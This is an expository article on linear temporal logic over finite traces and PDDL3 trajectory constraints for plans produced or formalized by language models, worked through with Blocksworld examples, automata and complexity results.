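# Temporal logic and PDDL3 constraints for plans generated by language models

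## Plans, traces and constraints on the path to a goal

In artificial intelligence, automated planning searches for a sequence of actions that leads from a given situation to a desired one. In classical planning, a plan succeeds if its final situation satisfies the goal, whatever happens along the way. People who give instructions usually also care how the goal is reached. A hospital robot should reach the ward without passing through the operating theatre, and a software agent should back up a database before deleting anything in it. Such requirements are called trajectory constraints because they apply to the whole course of a plan. Linear temporal logic (LTL) and PDDL3, a version of the standard planning language, can both express them exactly. Large language models now produce plans themselves and also translate everyday instructions into formal languages from which other programs compute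 plans. In either role, a model can handle the goal correctly but get the trajectory constraints wrong.

### Planning problems and state traces

PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, puts the general and particular parts of a planning problem in separate files. The domain file declares the actions and the predicates, which are the properties and relations that objects can have. The problem file specifies the objects, the initial state and the goal. Each action has a precondition, which must be true before the action can take place, and effects, which are the changes it makes.

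Blocksworld, a test domain several decades old, is a small example of all of this. One robot arm rearranges blocks on a table and holds at most one block at a time. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (Huang, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) describes the domain with five predicates: on(x, y), meaning x is on y; on-table(x); holding(x); arm-empty; and clear(x), meaning nothing is on x and the arm is not holding it. The domain has four actions.

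| Action | Precondition | Becomes true | Becomes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| pick_up(x) | clear(x), on-table(x), arm-empty | holding(x) | clear(x), on-table(x), arm-empty |
| put_down(x) | holding(x) | clear(x), on-table(x), arm-empty | holding(x) |
| stack(x, y) | holding(x), clear(y) | on(x, y), clear(x), arm-empty | holding(x), clear(y) |
| unstack(x, y) | on(x, y), clear(x), arm-empty | holding(x), clear(y) | on(x, y), clear(x), arm-empty |

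Instantiation replaces variables with objects, so on(x, y) becomes on(red, blue). The result is an atomic proposition, a basic statement that is true or false at each step. With three blocks there are sixteen atomic propositions, excluding those that place a block on itself. A state is the set of atomic propositions that are true, and any proposition not in the set is false.

In an example from the same paper, a red block is on a blue one, a yellow block is beside them on the table, and the goal is on(blue, red). The plan is unstack(red, blue), put_down(red), pick_up(blue), stack(blue, red). Executing it produces a state trace, the sequence of states the plan passes through, which always has one more state than the plan has actions.

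| State | Action that leads to it | True atomic propositions |
|---|---|---|
| s0 | (initial state) | on(red, blue), on-table(blue), on-table(yellow), clear(red), clear(yellow), arm-empty |
| s1 | unstack(red, blue) | holding(red), on-table(blue), on-table(yellow), clear(blue), clear(yellow) |
| s2 | put_down(red) | on-table(red), on-table(blue), on-table(yellow), clear(red), clear(blue), clear(yellow), arm-empty |
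| s3 | pick_up(blue) | holding(blue), on-table(red), on-table(yellow), clear(red), clear(yellow) |
| s4 | stack(blue, red) | on(blue, red), on-table(red), on-table(yellow), clear(blue), clear(yellow), arm-empty |

Each row follows from the one above by a single rule. If del(a) is the set of propositions that action a makes false and add(a) the set that it makes true, then

s_{i+1} = (s_i \ del(a_i)) ∪ add(a_i).

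The order of the actions matters. In s1 the arm is full, so pick_up(blue) is impossible there, although blue is clear.

Mantenoglou, Bonassi and colleagues (2025) define validity for plans subject to constraints in *Two Constraint Compilation Methods for Lifted Planning*. A plan a_0, …, a_{n−1} with the trace σ = s_0, …, s_n is valid when s_0 is the initial state, each s_i with i < n satisfies the precondition of a_i, s_n satisfies the goal, and σ as a whole satisfies every constraint in a set C. In a classical planning problem, C is empty.

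### What a goal cannot express

Suppose someone adds one sentence to the task: never put red on yellow. The plan above obeys it, since on(red, yellow) is absent from all five states. The obvious way to enforce it is to extend the goal, asking for on(blue, red) and not on(red, yellow). That does rule out the plan unstack(red, blue), stack(red, yellow), pick_up(blue), stack(blue, red), which ends in a tower of three with yellow at the bottom. It does nothing about a longer plan:

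unstack(red, blue), stack(red, yellow), unstack(red, yellow), put_down(red), pick_up(blue), stack(blue, red).

Here the arm puts red on yellow, takes it off again and continues as before. The last state is s4, the same as in the plan without this detour. A goal is a condition on the last state alone, so either both plans satisfy a given goal or neither does.

Rewriting the actions is one solution. To enforce a similar prohibition, against stacking one particular block on another, Huang and colleagues add a predicate do-not-stack to the domain and make its absence a precondition of stacking. This works, but it blurs the difference between what the arm cannot do and what somebody has forbidden. Gerevini and Long (2005) separate the two in *Plan Constraints and Preferences in PDDL3*, the report that introduced PDDL3. They let domain authors list safety conditions, legal rules and operating procedures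 as constraints, on the grounds that every valid plan must respect them even though they are not physical limits.

### States, actions and preferences

"Never put red on yellow" can be read as a state constraint, which requires on(red, yellow) to be false in every state of the trace, or as an action constraint, which forbids stack(red, yellow) in the plan. In the problem above, the same plans satisfy both constraints, because on(red, yellow) is false in s0 and only stack(red, yellow) can make it true. If red starts on yellow, the initial state already violates the state constraint, but a plan can still satisfy the action constraint.

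Other sentences lean clearly one way. One of the examples that Huang and colleagues attach to this problem demands that whoever moves the red block move the yellow one immediately afterwards. Their plan for it inserts pick_up(yellow) and put_down(yellow) between put_down(red) and pick_up(blue). The detour brings the blocks back to s2 and contributes nothing to the goal. The domain has no action named "move", so anyone formalizing the sentence must first decide that unstack followed by put_down counts as one move. Another of their examples is about states: once work begins, no stack may ever be more than one block high. The goal is itself a stack of two, so no plan exists, and the right answer is to report that. (They also use "constraint" for sentences that change the initial state or the goal. Such a sentence alters the problem and leaves the path free.)

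All of these are hard constraints, so a plan that breaks one is not valid. Gerevini and Long also allow preferences, which a user would like satisfied but will give up if they take too many resources or conflict with something else. A plan that violates a preference is still valid but scores worse. The user gives each preference a weight, and each violated preference adds its full weight to the plan's score, however close the plan came to satisfying it. Lower scores are better. In an example from *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3* (Gerevini and Long, 2006), three preferences weigh 10, 5 and 1. A plan that violates the first and third scores 11, so it is worse than a plan that violates the second and third, which scores 6.

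The same sum can include fuel or time, which is a drawback when a safety rule is written as a preference. A planner that optimizes the total will break the rule whenever doing so reduces the other terms by more than the penalty for breaking it. Rules that must never be broken should therefore be hard constraints.

### Two roles for a language model

In direct planning, a language model writes the action sequence itself from a description of the task. In formalizing, it writes a formal description of the task, such as a PDDL domain and problem, and a solver computes the plan. The solver is often a symbolic planner, a search program that contains no language model. *LLMs as Planning Formalizers* (Tantakoun, Muise and Zhu, 2025) surveys about 80 papers on using language models to help construct planning models.

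Direct planning has improved greatly. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave models 360 new tasks, written as PDDL files, in eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. They checked every answer with VAL, a program that executes a plan step by step and checks the result. GPT-3.5 solved none of the tasks, GPT-5 solved 205 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. Scorpion Maidu, the strongest symbolic planner in the comparison, solved 234. When the researchers replaced every meaningful name with a random string, which makes no difference to a symbolic planner, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 231 and GPT-5 solved 152.

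Gemini's lead does not hold in every domain. In Rovers, it solved 16 of 45 tasks, while Scorpion Maidu solved 31. A language model may also return an invalid plan or miss a plan that exists, and VAL was used to reject the invalid ones. The tasks required only that the actions be executable and reach the goal, so a high score is weak evidence that a model will respect a prohibition along the way.

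When a language model formalizes a task, the solver's guarantee is relative to the description the model wrote, as *PDDLCoder* (2026) notes, so it is useful only if that description matches the task. Formalizing also does not always outperform direct planning. Huang and colleagues found that direct planning did better overall, with and without constraints. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) reports better results for formalizing on all three domains in its comparison, but its formalizing system also had training and feedback from the planner, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of formalizing. In *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) built problems whose short, natural descriptions expand into very large PDDL files, and found that formalizing does not always scale to them. Their remedy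 is to have the model write a program that generates the PDDL.

When a language model formalizes the problem for a solver, the formal constraint is part of the solver's input, and a sound solver returns only plans that satisfy it. When the model writes the plan directly, it may receive the constraint only in English, and the formula is applied outside the model. A checker can compute the state trace of the finished plan and evaluate the formula on it, or a monitor can use the formula to rule out forbidden actions while the model is still choosing them.

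Each of these arrangements needs a formula, and language models increasingly write the formula as well as the plan. If a model swaps two arguments and writes "never on(yellow, red)" instead of "never on(red, yellow)", the six-action plan that puts red on yellow and takes it off again passes every formal check, even though it violates the intended constraint.

### Origins

Temporal logic entered computing as a way to reason about programs that are not supposed to stop. In *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, Pnueli (1977) argued that the usual idea of correctness, which relates a program's input to its final output, does not suit operating systems, which normally never halt. He instead considered two kinds of property that an execution, a sequence of states s0, s1, …, can have. Invariance means that something holds throughout the execution, for instance that two programs are never both inside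 a section of code reserved for one at a time. Eventuality means that whenever one situation arises, another will follow, as when a system grants every request it receives. His model needs only a set of states, a transition relation and an initial state, and he remarked that it also covers programs that manipulate physical objects, such as those that control robots, where a rule like "never put red on yellow" would be an invariance.

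*Planning for Temporally Extended Goals* (Bacchus and Kabanza, 1998) introduced temporally extended goals to planning. Such a goal is a formula about the plan's whole sequence of states, such as keeping the door closed throughout or confirming the hotel before booking the flight. PDDL3 followed in 2005 as the language of the fifth International Planning Competition. Gerevini and Long gave it a small set of operators, including "always" and "sometime", and redefined validity so that the entire trajectory has to satisfy the goal. In earlier versions, only the last state had to. They saw value in constraints on which actions occur, but restricted the operators to state predicates.

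Bauer and Haslum (2010) point out in *LTL Goal Specifications Revisited* that the operators of PDDL3 correspond to a limited part of LTL. They also note that LTL fits planning of any kind awkwardly, because its formulas are evaluated over infinite sequences of states. This suits a program that never halts, but a plan ends. The most common remedy, in use since Bacchus and Kabanza, treats the last state as if it repeated forever. This follows the classical assumption that only the plan's actions change the world. Other researchers evaluate formulas directly on the finite trace, which can give a different answer about what has to be true "next" once the plan has stopped.

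## How linear temporal logic is read over a finite plan

LTLf, the version of LTL for finite sequences, has the same syntax as LTL. A formula combines atomic propositions using the connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then), and temporal operators, which relate one step of a trace to later steps. On a state trace s0, …, sn, every formula is true or false at each step i from 0 to n. The trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at step 0. The truth conditions below follow *Reasoning on LTL on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali, 2014), and the operator letters follow *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (Fionda, Ielo and Ricca, 2026). Many papers write ○, ◇ and □ for X, F and G.

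| Name | Formula | True at step i if |
|---|---|---|
| atomic proposition | p | p is in s_i |
| next | X φ | i < n and φ is true at step i+1 |
| weak next | X_w φ | i = n, or φ is true at step i+1 |
| eventually | F φ | φ is true at some step from i to n |
| always | G φ | φ is true at every step from i to n |
| until | φ U ψ | ψ is true at some step j from i to n, and φ is true at every step from i to j−1 |
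| weak until | φ W ψ | φ U ψ is true at step i, or G φ is true at step i |

Only X and U are basic. F φ abbreviates true U φ, G φ abbreviates ¬F¬φ, and X_w φ abbreviates ¬X¬φ.

"Until" differs slightly from the English word. φ U ψ is true only if ψ eventually becomes true, whereas φ W ψ is also true if ψ never does and φ stays true to the end. Neither requires φ to stop being true once ψ is true, and if ψ is already true at step i, both formulas are true there regardless of φ. The order of the arguments is also easy to get wrong. *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo and Vardi, 2013), the usual reference for LTLf, swaps them in an informal explanation of φ U ψ, although its formal definition is correct.

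Here are five formulas evaluated on the trace s0 to s4 of the Blocksworld plan, in which the arm takes red off blue, puts red on the table and stacks blue on red.

| Formula | In English | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| G ¬on(red, yellow) | Red is never on yellow | true | on(red, yellow) is absent from all five states |
| ¬holding(blue) U on-table(red) | The arm does not hold blue until red is on the table | true | Red is on the table from s2, and the arm does not hold blue in s0 or s1 |
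| G(holding(red) → F on-table(red)) | Whenever the arm holds red, red is on the table then or later | true | The arm holds red only in s1, and red is on the table in s2 |
| clear(red) U on(blue, red) | Red stays clear until blue is on it | false | Blue is on red only in s4, and red is not clear in s1 |
| G(clear(blue) → F holding(blue)) | Whenever blue is clear, the arm holds it then or later | false | Blue is clear in s4, and no state follows |

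The formula clear(red) U on(blue, red) fails because the arm holds red before blue is on it, and the domain does not count a held block as clear. The formula G(clear(blue) → F holding(blue)) fails because blue is clear in the final state, on top of red, and there is no later state in which the arm could be holding it. The arm does pick blue up after s1 and s2, but the formula requires this every time blue is clear.

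### Why plans need a finite reading

In Pnueli's LTL there is no last step, so some formulas that make sense for a program are impossible for a plan. De Giacomo and colleagues give an example with four parts:

F a ∧ G(a → F b) ∧ G(b → F a) ∧ G(¬a ∨ ¬b).

Suppose a and b mean that a robot is in room a and room b, respectively. A formula requires the robot to visit a at some point, go to b after every visit to a, go to a after every visit to b, and never be in both at once. The robot can satisfy this formula by alternating between the rooms forever, but no finite plan satisfies it, because the last visit to either room would have to be followed by a visit to the other.

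Ignoring this difference also causes errors in software. A Büchi automaton accepts an infinite sequence if it passes through an accepting state infinitely often. Planning researchers had proposed converting LTL formulas into Büchi automata and running them on finite plans, accepting any plan that ended in an accepting state. De Giacomo and colleagues show that this method is wrong in general. The Büchi automaton for the patrol formula has an accepting state, but a correct automaton for finite traces accepts no traces.

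Combinations of "always" and "eventually" also lose their usual meaning. On an infinite sequence, GF p means that p is true infinitely often, and FG p means that p is true at every step from some point on. On a finite trace, each is true exactly when p is true in the last state, s_n. GF p requires F p to be true at step n, and since no step follows n, p must be true in s_n. Conversely, if p is true in s_n, then F p is true at every step, so GF p is true. FG p requires p to be true from some step j through step n, which includes s_n, and if p is true in s_n, then j = n satisfies this. On the Blocksworld trace, GF on(blue, red) is true because blue is on red in the last state, although it is not in the other four. De Giacomo and Vardi conclude that nesting these two operators directly is pointless in LTLf. Nesting them remains useful when a connective separates them, as in G(p → F q).

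Formulas of this kind still appear alongside finite traces. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark that pairs English requirements with LTL formulas and short example traces. One requirement is that an agent keep photographing a motorcycle until, from some point on, a traffic light changes to red infinitely often. The formula has the form p U GF q. Over a finite trace, it means only that the light changes to red in the last state. The photographing condition p has no effect on either finite or infinite traces, because GF q has the same value at every step. If GF q is true at all, it is true at step 0, so p need not be true anywhere.

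Bauer and Haslum prove that repeating the last state forever, a common way to read LTL over a finite plan, gives the same result as LTLf for every formula without a "next" operator. Once the last state starts repeating, the remaining sequence is the same at every step, so any formula that becomes true during the repetition is already true at the last real state.

### Strong and weak next

At the last step, X φ is false and X_w φ is true, whatever φ is. People call X "strong next" to distinguish it from X_w. In LTL, ¬X φ and X ¬φ are equivalent, but in LTLf they differ at the last step, where ¬X φ is true and X ¬φ is false. If the last state is treated as repeating, there is only one "next" operator, and at the last step X φ has the same value as φ. These three readings of "next" can give different truth values on the Blocksworld trace.

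| Requirement | Strong next | Weak next | Last state repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| G(on(blue, red) → next on(blue, red)) | false | true | true |
| G(arm-empty → next ¬arm-empty) | false | true | false |

G(on(blue, red) → X on(blue, red)) expresses "once blue is on red, it stays there" if X is weak next. With strong next, X on(blue, red) is false in the last state because no state follows it. The goal requires blue to be on red in that state, so no plan can satisfy both the formula and the goal.

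Specialists have made mistakes with the next operator. DECLARE, a language for describing business processes, provides LTLf patterns, including one meant to prohibit task b immediately after task a. De Giacomo and colleagues found that its formula uses strong next, which requires a next step to exist, and so also prohibits a from being the last task, an effect that no informal description of the pattern mentions. They correct the formula by using weak next, which doesn't require a next step.

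Strong next is sometimes the right choice. Fionda and colleagues give the example of a delivery robot that must charge immediately after its battery runs low, written G(low → X charge). If the battery is low in the last state, the trace violates the formula, whatever happened earlier. This is correct if the robot must not finish with a low battery, but if it may charge after the plan ends, the formula needs weak next.

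Greenman, Prasad and colleagues (2024), in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, tested how well people handle such differences. They surveyed two successive classes on a course that used LTLf (22 and 18 students) and 24 people recruited through a research symposium on finite-trace logics. One task was to turn English sentences into LTL and LTLf formulas. The two classes got 21% and 25% of these answers wrong, and the symposium group got 34% wrong. The groups should not be ranked on these figures, because the symposium group answered a random subset of the questions, many of them in a 15-minute session without a refresher on LTLf. Common mistakes included formulas that wrongly constrained the length of the trace.

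### Testing a formula against a plan

A program can test a formula while a plan is still growing, by rewriting the formula after each new state. This is progression. It splits a formula into a condition on the current state and a new formula for the rest of the trace, using equivalences such as these:

- F φ = φ ∨ X F φ
- G φ = φ ∧ X_w G φ
- φ U ψ = ψ ∨ (φ ∧ X(φ U ψ))

The program replaces each proposition about the current state with true or false and simplifies the formula. It then removes the outer X or X_w from what remains to get the formula for the next state. At the last state, it replaces each remaining X φ with false and each X_w φ with true, as their definitions require. A plan therefore fails an "eventually" constraint that it hasn't fulfilled by the end, and satisfies an "always" constraint that it has never broken.

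Let R be the formula G(holding(red) → F on-table(red)). On the Blocksworld trace, progression runs as follows.

| State read | holding(red) | on-table(red) | Formula for the rest of the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | false | false | R |
| s1 | true | false | R ∧ F on-table(red) |
| s2 | false | true | R |
| s3 | false | true | R |
| s4 | false | true | none; the result is true |

Picking up red in s1 creates an obligation to put it on the table, and putting it there in s2 meets that obligation. By contrast, the plan unstack(red, blue), stack(red, yellow), pick_up(blue), stack(blue, red) reaches the goal on(blue, red) but never puts red on the table. The obligation from s1 is still unmet at the last state, so the formula is false.

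Only two formulas, R and R ∧ F on-table(red), can remain between one state of the trace and the next, however long the trace is. Each formula becomes a state of a finite automaton, a machine that reads the trace and changes state according to fixed rules.

```
             holding(red) ∧ ¬on-table(red)
start --> ((A)) --------------------------> (B)
            ^                                |
            +--------- on-table(red) --------+

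A: R remains; stay in A on any other input
B: R ∧ F on-table(red) remains; stay in B while red is not on the table
```

The double brackets mark A as accepting, so a trace satisfies R if the automaton is in A after reading the last state. The automaton goes through A, B, A, A, A as it reads s0 to s4. With the plan that leaves red on yellow, the automaton enters B at the second state and stays there.

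A partial plan that has reached B can still succeed, because the arm can still put red on the table. In contrast, the avoidance constraint G ¬on(red, yellow) progresses to false as soon as red is on yellow. No later action can change that, so a planner can abandon the partial plan at once. In an automaton, such dead ends are the states from which no path leads to an accepting state. But the automaton encodes only the formula, not the domain, so it can't detect a dead end that arises because no available action can do what the formula still requires.

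Bauer and Haslum also discuss a three-valued version of LTL from runtime verification, the practice of checking programs while they run. A formula is true on a finite trace if every infinite continuation of the trace satisfies it, false if none does, and inconclusive otherwise. Accepting only plans that make the formula true would guarantee the requirement whatever happened after the plan ended, but it would also rule out every plan for "never put red on yellow", since someone might put red on yellow afterwards.

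The result "false" is little help in repairing a failed plan. Fionda and colleagues compute two kinds of explanation: a minimal set of facts about the trace that guarantees the violation, and a minimal set of facts that would remove it if changed. For R and the plan that leaves red on yellow, the first kind is holding(red) at step 1 and the absence of on-table(red) at steps 1 to 4. Changing any one of these five facts would satisfy R. However, the method treats the facts as independent, so some of the changes are physically impossible, such as having red on the table at step 1 while the arm holds it.

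### The cost of checking and planning

Checking a finished plan takes little computation. The equivalences above determine the value of each part of a formula at step i from values at steps i and i+1, so a program can work backward from the last state and fill in one table entry for each part of the formula at each step.

It is harder to decide whether any trace satisfies a formula, which is called the satisfiability problem. Solving it before planning starts can expose requirements that contradict each other. De Giacomo and Vardi show that the problem is PSPACE-complete for LTLf. This means that an algorithm can solve it using memory polynomial in the length of the formula, and that it is at least as hard as every other problem solvable in polynomial memory. All known algorithms need exponential time in the worst case. De Giacomo and Vardi prove the hardness using classical planning, which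 is itself PSPACE-complete. They write a whole planning problem, including preconditions, effects, initial state and goal, as one LTLf formula that is satisfiable exactly when a plan exists.

Checking satisfiability has the same worst-case complexity for LTL and LTLf, but an algorithm for LTL has to find a suitable cycle, because LTL is read over infinite sequences, whereas one for LTLf only needs to find a finite trace. *LTLf satisfiability checking* (2014) reports a significant speed-up from exploiting this difference. According to Fionda and colleagues, bounding the length of the trace lowers the complexity further, making the problem NP-complete.

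Progression can also require a lot of computation, since each new state may double the length of the formula. Simplifying the formula does not always help. Bauer and Haslum cite a proof that for some formulas and traces, every way of writing the remaining formula is exponentially longer than the original.

If an automaton is built from the formula before the search, checking each new state takes constant time. De Giacomo and colleagues build one directly from an LTLf formula, using sets of its subformulas as states. This automaton is nondeterministic, so it may have several possible moves for the same input, and its number of states is at most exponential in the length of the formula. Making it deterministic, with exactly one move for each input, can increase the number of states exponentially again. In *Synthesis for LTL and LDL on Finite Traces*, De Giacomo and Vardi (2015) need the deterministic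 version to compute strategies that satisfy a formula whatever the environment does, so their method is doubly exponential. These are worst cases, and the automaton for R has two states.

Formulas that look backward in time avoid one of the two exponentials. They use conditions such as "red was on the table at some earlier step", evaluated at the end of the trace, instead of "red will be on the table". *Pure-past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo and colleagues, 2020) points out that these formulas have the same expressive power as LTLf, but translating between the two takes a lot of computation, so people benefit only if they write their requirements in the past form from the start. *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* (2024) extends both languages to infinite traces, where the deterministic automaton is still doubly exponential for the forward-looking language and singly exponential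 for the backward-looking one.

### Common patterns

Most requirements on plans fit a few short patterns. In the table, p, a and b can be any statements about a state, or propositions that name actions.

| Pattern | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | G ¬p | The robot never enters the operating theatre |
| Visit | F p | The robot reaches the pharmacy at some point |
| Ordering | ¬b W a | No data is deleted until a backup exists |
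| Response | G(a → F b) | A delivery follows every request |
| Immediate succession | G(a → X b) | Whenever the battery is low, the robot charges at the next step |

Several of these patterns are weaker than the English they usually translate. The ordering pattern allows a and b to become true at the same step, while ¬b W (a ∧ ¬b) rules this out. If a is a backup and b is a deletion, the ordering pattern also allows any number of deletions after one backup. If each deletion must have its own backup, the specification also needs G(b → X_w(¬b W a)).

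The response pattern lets one delivery satisfy several requests. DECLARE's formula G(a → X(¬a U b)), where a is a request and b is a delivery, requires a delivery between any two requests and after the last one.

The last pattern has the problem with strong next described above, and longer delays make it worse. English and colleagues' benchmark includes a requirement that if the agent delivers aid and then requests assistance at the next step, it must avoid a gas leak at the step after that. They write this with two strong "next" operators in a row, so a trace that ends with the request for assistance violates it, even if the agent was nowhere near the leak.

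Authors can combine the patterns, but each combination needs checking against the intended meaning. Bauer and Haslum give a lift example meant to express that a passenger going up travels only upward after boarding. The formula has the form G(boarded → (above-origin U served)), where "above-origin" means that the lift is above the floor where the passenger got on. This condition is weaker than the intended one, because a lift that carries the passenger up four floors and back down two is still above the starting floor the whole time.

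### Limits of the language

LTLf can express a count only by repeating operators. "At least three states with p" is F(p ∧ X F(p ∧ X F p)), and each additional state adds another level of nesting. "p within ten steps" is p ∨ X p ∨ X X p and so on, with eleven alternatives.

De Giacomo and Vardi show that no LTLf formula can express that a trace has an even number of states. LTLf also cannot require a robot to report at every second step while leaving it free to report or not at the steps between. Regular expressions can describe both properties, so De Giacomo and Vardi propose linear dynamic logic over finite traces (LDLf), which puts regular expressions inside the temporal operators. Satisfiability is still PSPACE-complete.

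A formula is also true or false of a single trace. It cannot require the shortest plan, or a plan that enters the corridor no more often than the alternatives do, because that would require comparing traces. For the same reason, it cannot express what an agent could have done. De Giacomo and Vardi give the example that LTLf can express that an action occurs only when its precondition is true, but not that the action is possible whenever its precondition is true.

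"Next" means the next state, however long the action leading to it takes. Counting steps is enough to express a deadline if every action takes one unit of time, but Bauer and Haslum note that if durations vary, LTL without clock times cannot express the deadlines that PDDL3 allows. Metric temporal logic adds time intervals to the operators, so F_[0,60] delivered means that the delivery happens within 60 time units. Signal temporal logic also adds real-valued quantities, so a formula can require a robot's speed to stay below half a metre per second for the first minute. An LTLf formula can use speed only after someone has reduced it to a proposition such as "slow".

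## The constraint operators of PDDL3 and how planners handle them

PDDL3 replaces the free-form formulas of LTLf with a short list of operators for common requirements. Constraints go in a block of the problem file headed :constraints, usually after the goal. The file also lists :constraints among its requirements, so that a planner can identify which features the problem uses. The block below adds four constraints to the Blocksworld problem in which red starts on blue and the goal is blue on red. PDDL puts each operator and predicate in front of its arguments and marks variables with a question mark.

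```
(:goal (on blue red))
(:constraints (and
  (always (not (on red yellow)))
  (sometime-after (holding red) (on-table red))
  (sometime-before (holding blue) (on-table red))
  (forall (?b - block) (at-most-once (holding ?b)))))
```

These constraints require that red is never on yellow, that whenever the arm holds red, red is on the table then or later, that the arm holds blue only after red has been on the table, and that the arm picks up each block at most once. The plan unstack(red, blue), put_down(red), pick_up(blue), stack(blue, red) satisfies all four. The domain file can also have a :constraints block, and a valid plan must satisfy both sets of constraints.

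A goal condition without an operator refers to the last state, as in earlier versions of PDDL, and (at end φ) makes this explicit. In LTLf, a proposition without an operator refers to the first state, so a PDDL goal φ has to be written as F(φ ∧ ¬X true), which means that φ is true at a step with no successor.

### Five operators for states and their order

The five operators without time limits have these meanings, where φ and ψ are conditions on a single state.

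| Constraint | Satisfied if | LTLf equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| (always φ) | φ is true in every state | G φ |
| (sometime φ) | φ is true in at least one state | F φ |
| (at-most-once φ) | the states where φ is true form at most one unbroken run | G(φ → (φ W G ¬φ)) |
| (sometime-before φ ψ) | whenever φ is true, ψ was true in an earlier state | ¬φ W (ψ ∧ ¬φ) |
| (sometime-after φ ψ) | whenever φ is true, ψ is true in that state or a later one | G(φ → F ψ) |

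In sometime-before, the condition that has to come first is the second argument. Neither sometime-before nor sometime-after requires φ to become true at all.

The name at-most-once is misleading, because the operator counts unbroken runs of states in which its condition holds. In the four-action plan's trace, red is on the table in s2, s3 and s4, which is one run, so (at-most-once (on-table red)) is satisfied. The arm is empty in s0, s2 and s4, which is three runs, so (at-most-once (arm-empty)) is violated. A run that begins in the initial state also counts. Since blue starts on the table, (at-most-once (on-table blue)) allows the arm to pick blue up but never to put it back on the table.

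Two published LTL versions of at-most-once are wrong on finite traces. Gerevini and Long use the strong "until" and write G(φ → (φ U G ¬φ)), which is false if φ is still true in the last state. In the example, blue is on red only in s4, the last state, so (at-most-once (on blue red)) is satisfied, but their formula is false. De Giacomo and colleagues give G(φ → (φ W ¬φ)), which is true on every trace, because φ either stays true to the end or stops being true at some point.

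The sometime-before operator is strict, so (sometime-before φ ψ) is violated if φ and ψ first become true in the same state. For example, no plan can satisfy (sometime-before (clear blue) (holding red)) and reach the goal. The arm cannot pick up blue until blue is clear, and it has to lift red off blue to clear it. That action, unstack(red, blue), makes both conditions true at once, and the arm has not held red in any earlier state. The ordinary ordering pattern, ¬clear(blue) W holding(red), is not strict, and the four-action plan satisfies it. A sometime-before constraint is also violated immediately if φ is true in the initial state.

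### Deadlines and time windows

Four more operators refer to time.

| Constraint | Informal meaning |
|---|---|
| (within t φ) | φ is true in some state no later than time t |
| (always-within t φ ψ) | whenever φ is true, ψ is true then or at most t later |
| (hold-during t1 t2 φ) | φ is true from t1 up to, but not including, t2 |
| (hold-after t φ) | φ is true after time t |

If actions have no durations, the numbers count happenings, the moments when one or more actions take effect. In a plan that executes one action at a time, each happening is one step. In the example, (within 2 (on-table red)) is satisfied because red is on the table in s2, but (within 3 (on blue red)) is violated because blue is on red only in s4. If actions have durations, the same operators express real deadlines. For example, one constraint from Gerevini and Long requires any rover whose energy falls below 5 units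 to be at a recharging point within 10 time units.

They define within and always-within formally, but explain hold-during and hold-after through a dummy proposition d that becomes true at a preset time. For hold-during, d is true during the window and the constraint becomes (always (imply d φ)), which agrees with the informal meaning. For hold-after, d is true from time t onward and the constraint becomes (sometime-after d φ). On a finite trace that lasts beyond t, this only requires φ to be true in the last state. De Giacomo and colleagues translate hold-after differently, requiring φ at some step after t. A modeller who wants φ to be true throughout the rest of the plan can use (always (imply d φ)), with a d that stays true from t onward, to avoid the ambiguity.

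### Preferences and how they are counted

Any constraint in the problem file becomes a preference when wrapped in (preference name …). The expression (is-violated name) gives the number of violated preferences with that name, and the plan's metric multiplies this number by a weight. A preference without a name gets a weight of 1.

The position of a quantifier affects the count. Suppose each block should be clear during at most one unbroken run of states.

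```
(preference p (forall (?b - block) (at-most-once (clear ?b))))
(forall (?b - block) (preference p (at-most-once (clear ?b))))
```

In the four-action plan, red is clear in s0 and again in s2 and s3, blue is clear in s1 and s2 and again in s4, and yellow is clear throughout. The top line declares one preference for all the blocks, so (is-violated p) is 1. The bottom line declares one preference per block, so the value is 2, with one violation each for red and blue. An action's precondition can also contain preferences, which count once for every occurrence of the action that violates them.

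Gerevini and Long give an example in which preferences compete with time. Someone has to finish three jobs and would also like to take a coffee break, have company during it and finish reviewing a paper. Lower scores are better. Each hour adds 5 points, and missing the break, the company and the review adds 2, 4 and 1. A plan that satisfies every preference takes eight hours and scores 40, while one that finishes the jobs in four hours and skips everything else scores 27.

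Gerevini and Long suggest minimizing (is-violated C) + 1 − 1/T, where T is the plan's total time, to give a preference C priority over time. If T is at least 1, then 1 − 1/T stays between 0 and 1, so no saving of time can make up for violating C. This guarantee fails for shorter plans because 1 − 1/T becomes negative and has no lower bound.

### What PDDL3 gives up and what it gains

*BNF Description of PDDL3.0* (Gerevini and Long, 2005) allows only "and", "forall" and, in problem files, "preference" outside the constraint operators. Inside them, it allows any non-temporal condition, including negation, "or", both quantifiers and comparisons between numbers. *BNF Grammar of PDDL3.0* (Gerevini, Haslum and colleagues) keeps the same restriction. The 2005 document also lists nine rules that would lift this restriction, but Gerevini and Long excluded them from the 2006 competition because they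 extend the language so much.

An author cannot join two PDDL3 constraints with "or", or put "exists" in front of one. For example, "some block never leaves the table" needs "exists" outside "always". The permitted form, (always (exists (?b - block) (on-table ?b))), lets a different block be on the table in each state. Every plan in the example satisfies it, because every tower rests on the table and the arm holds at most one block. The grammar also excludes chains such as G(holding(red) → F(on-table(red) ∧ F holding(blue))), because they nest one temporal operator inside another.

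PDDL3 also has no "until" or "next", and its operators cannot refer to actions. Gerevini and Long left out "until" to limit the work for competitors, although they give a natural example of its use, in which a truck that arrives at a depot must stay there until it is loaded. Their objection to "next" is more fundamental, because when actions overlap, the next state may result from an unrelated action elsewhere in the plan. They therefore consider a deadline with always-within more realistic.

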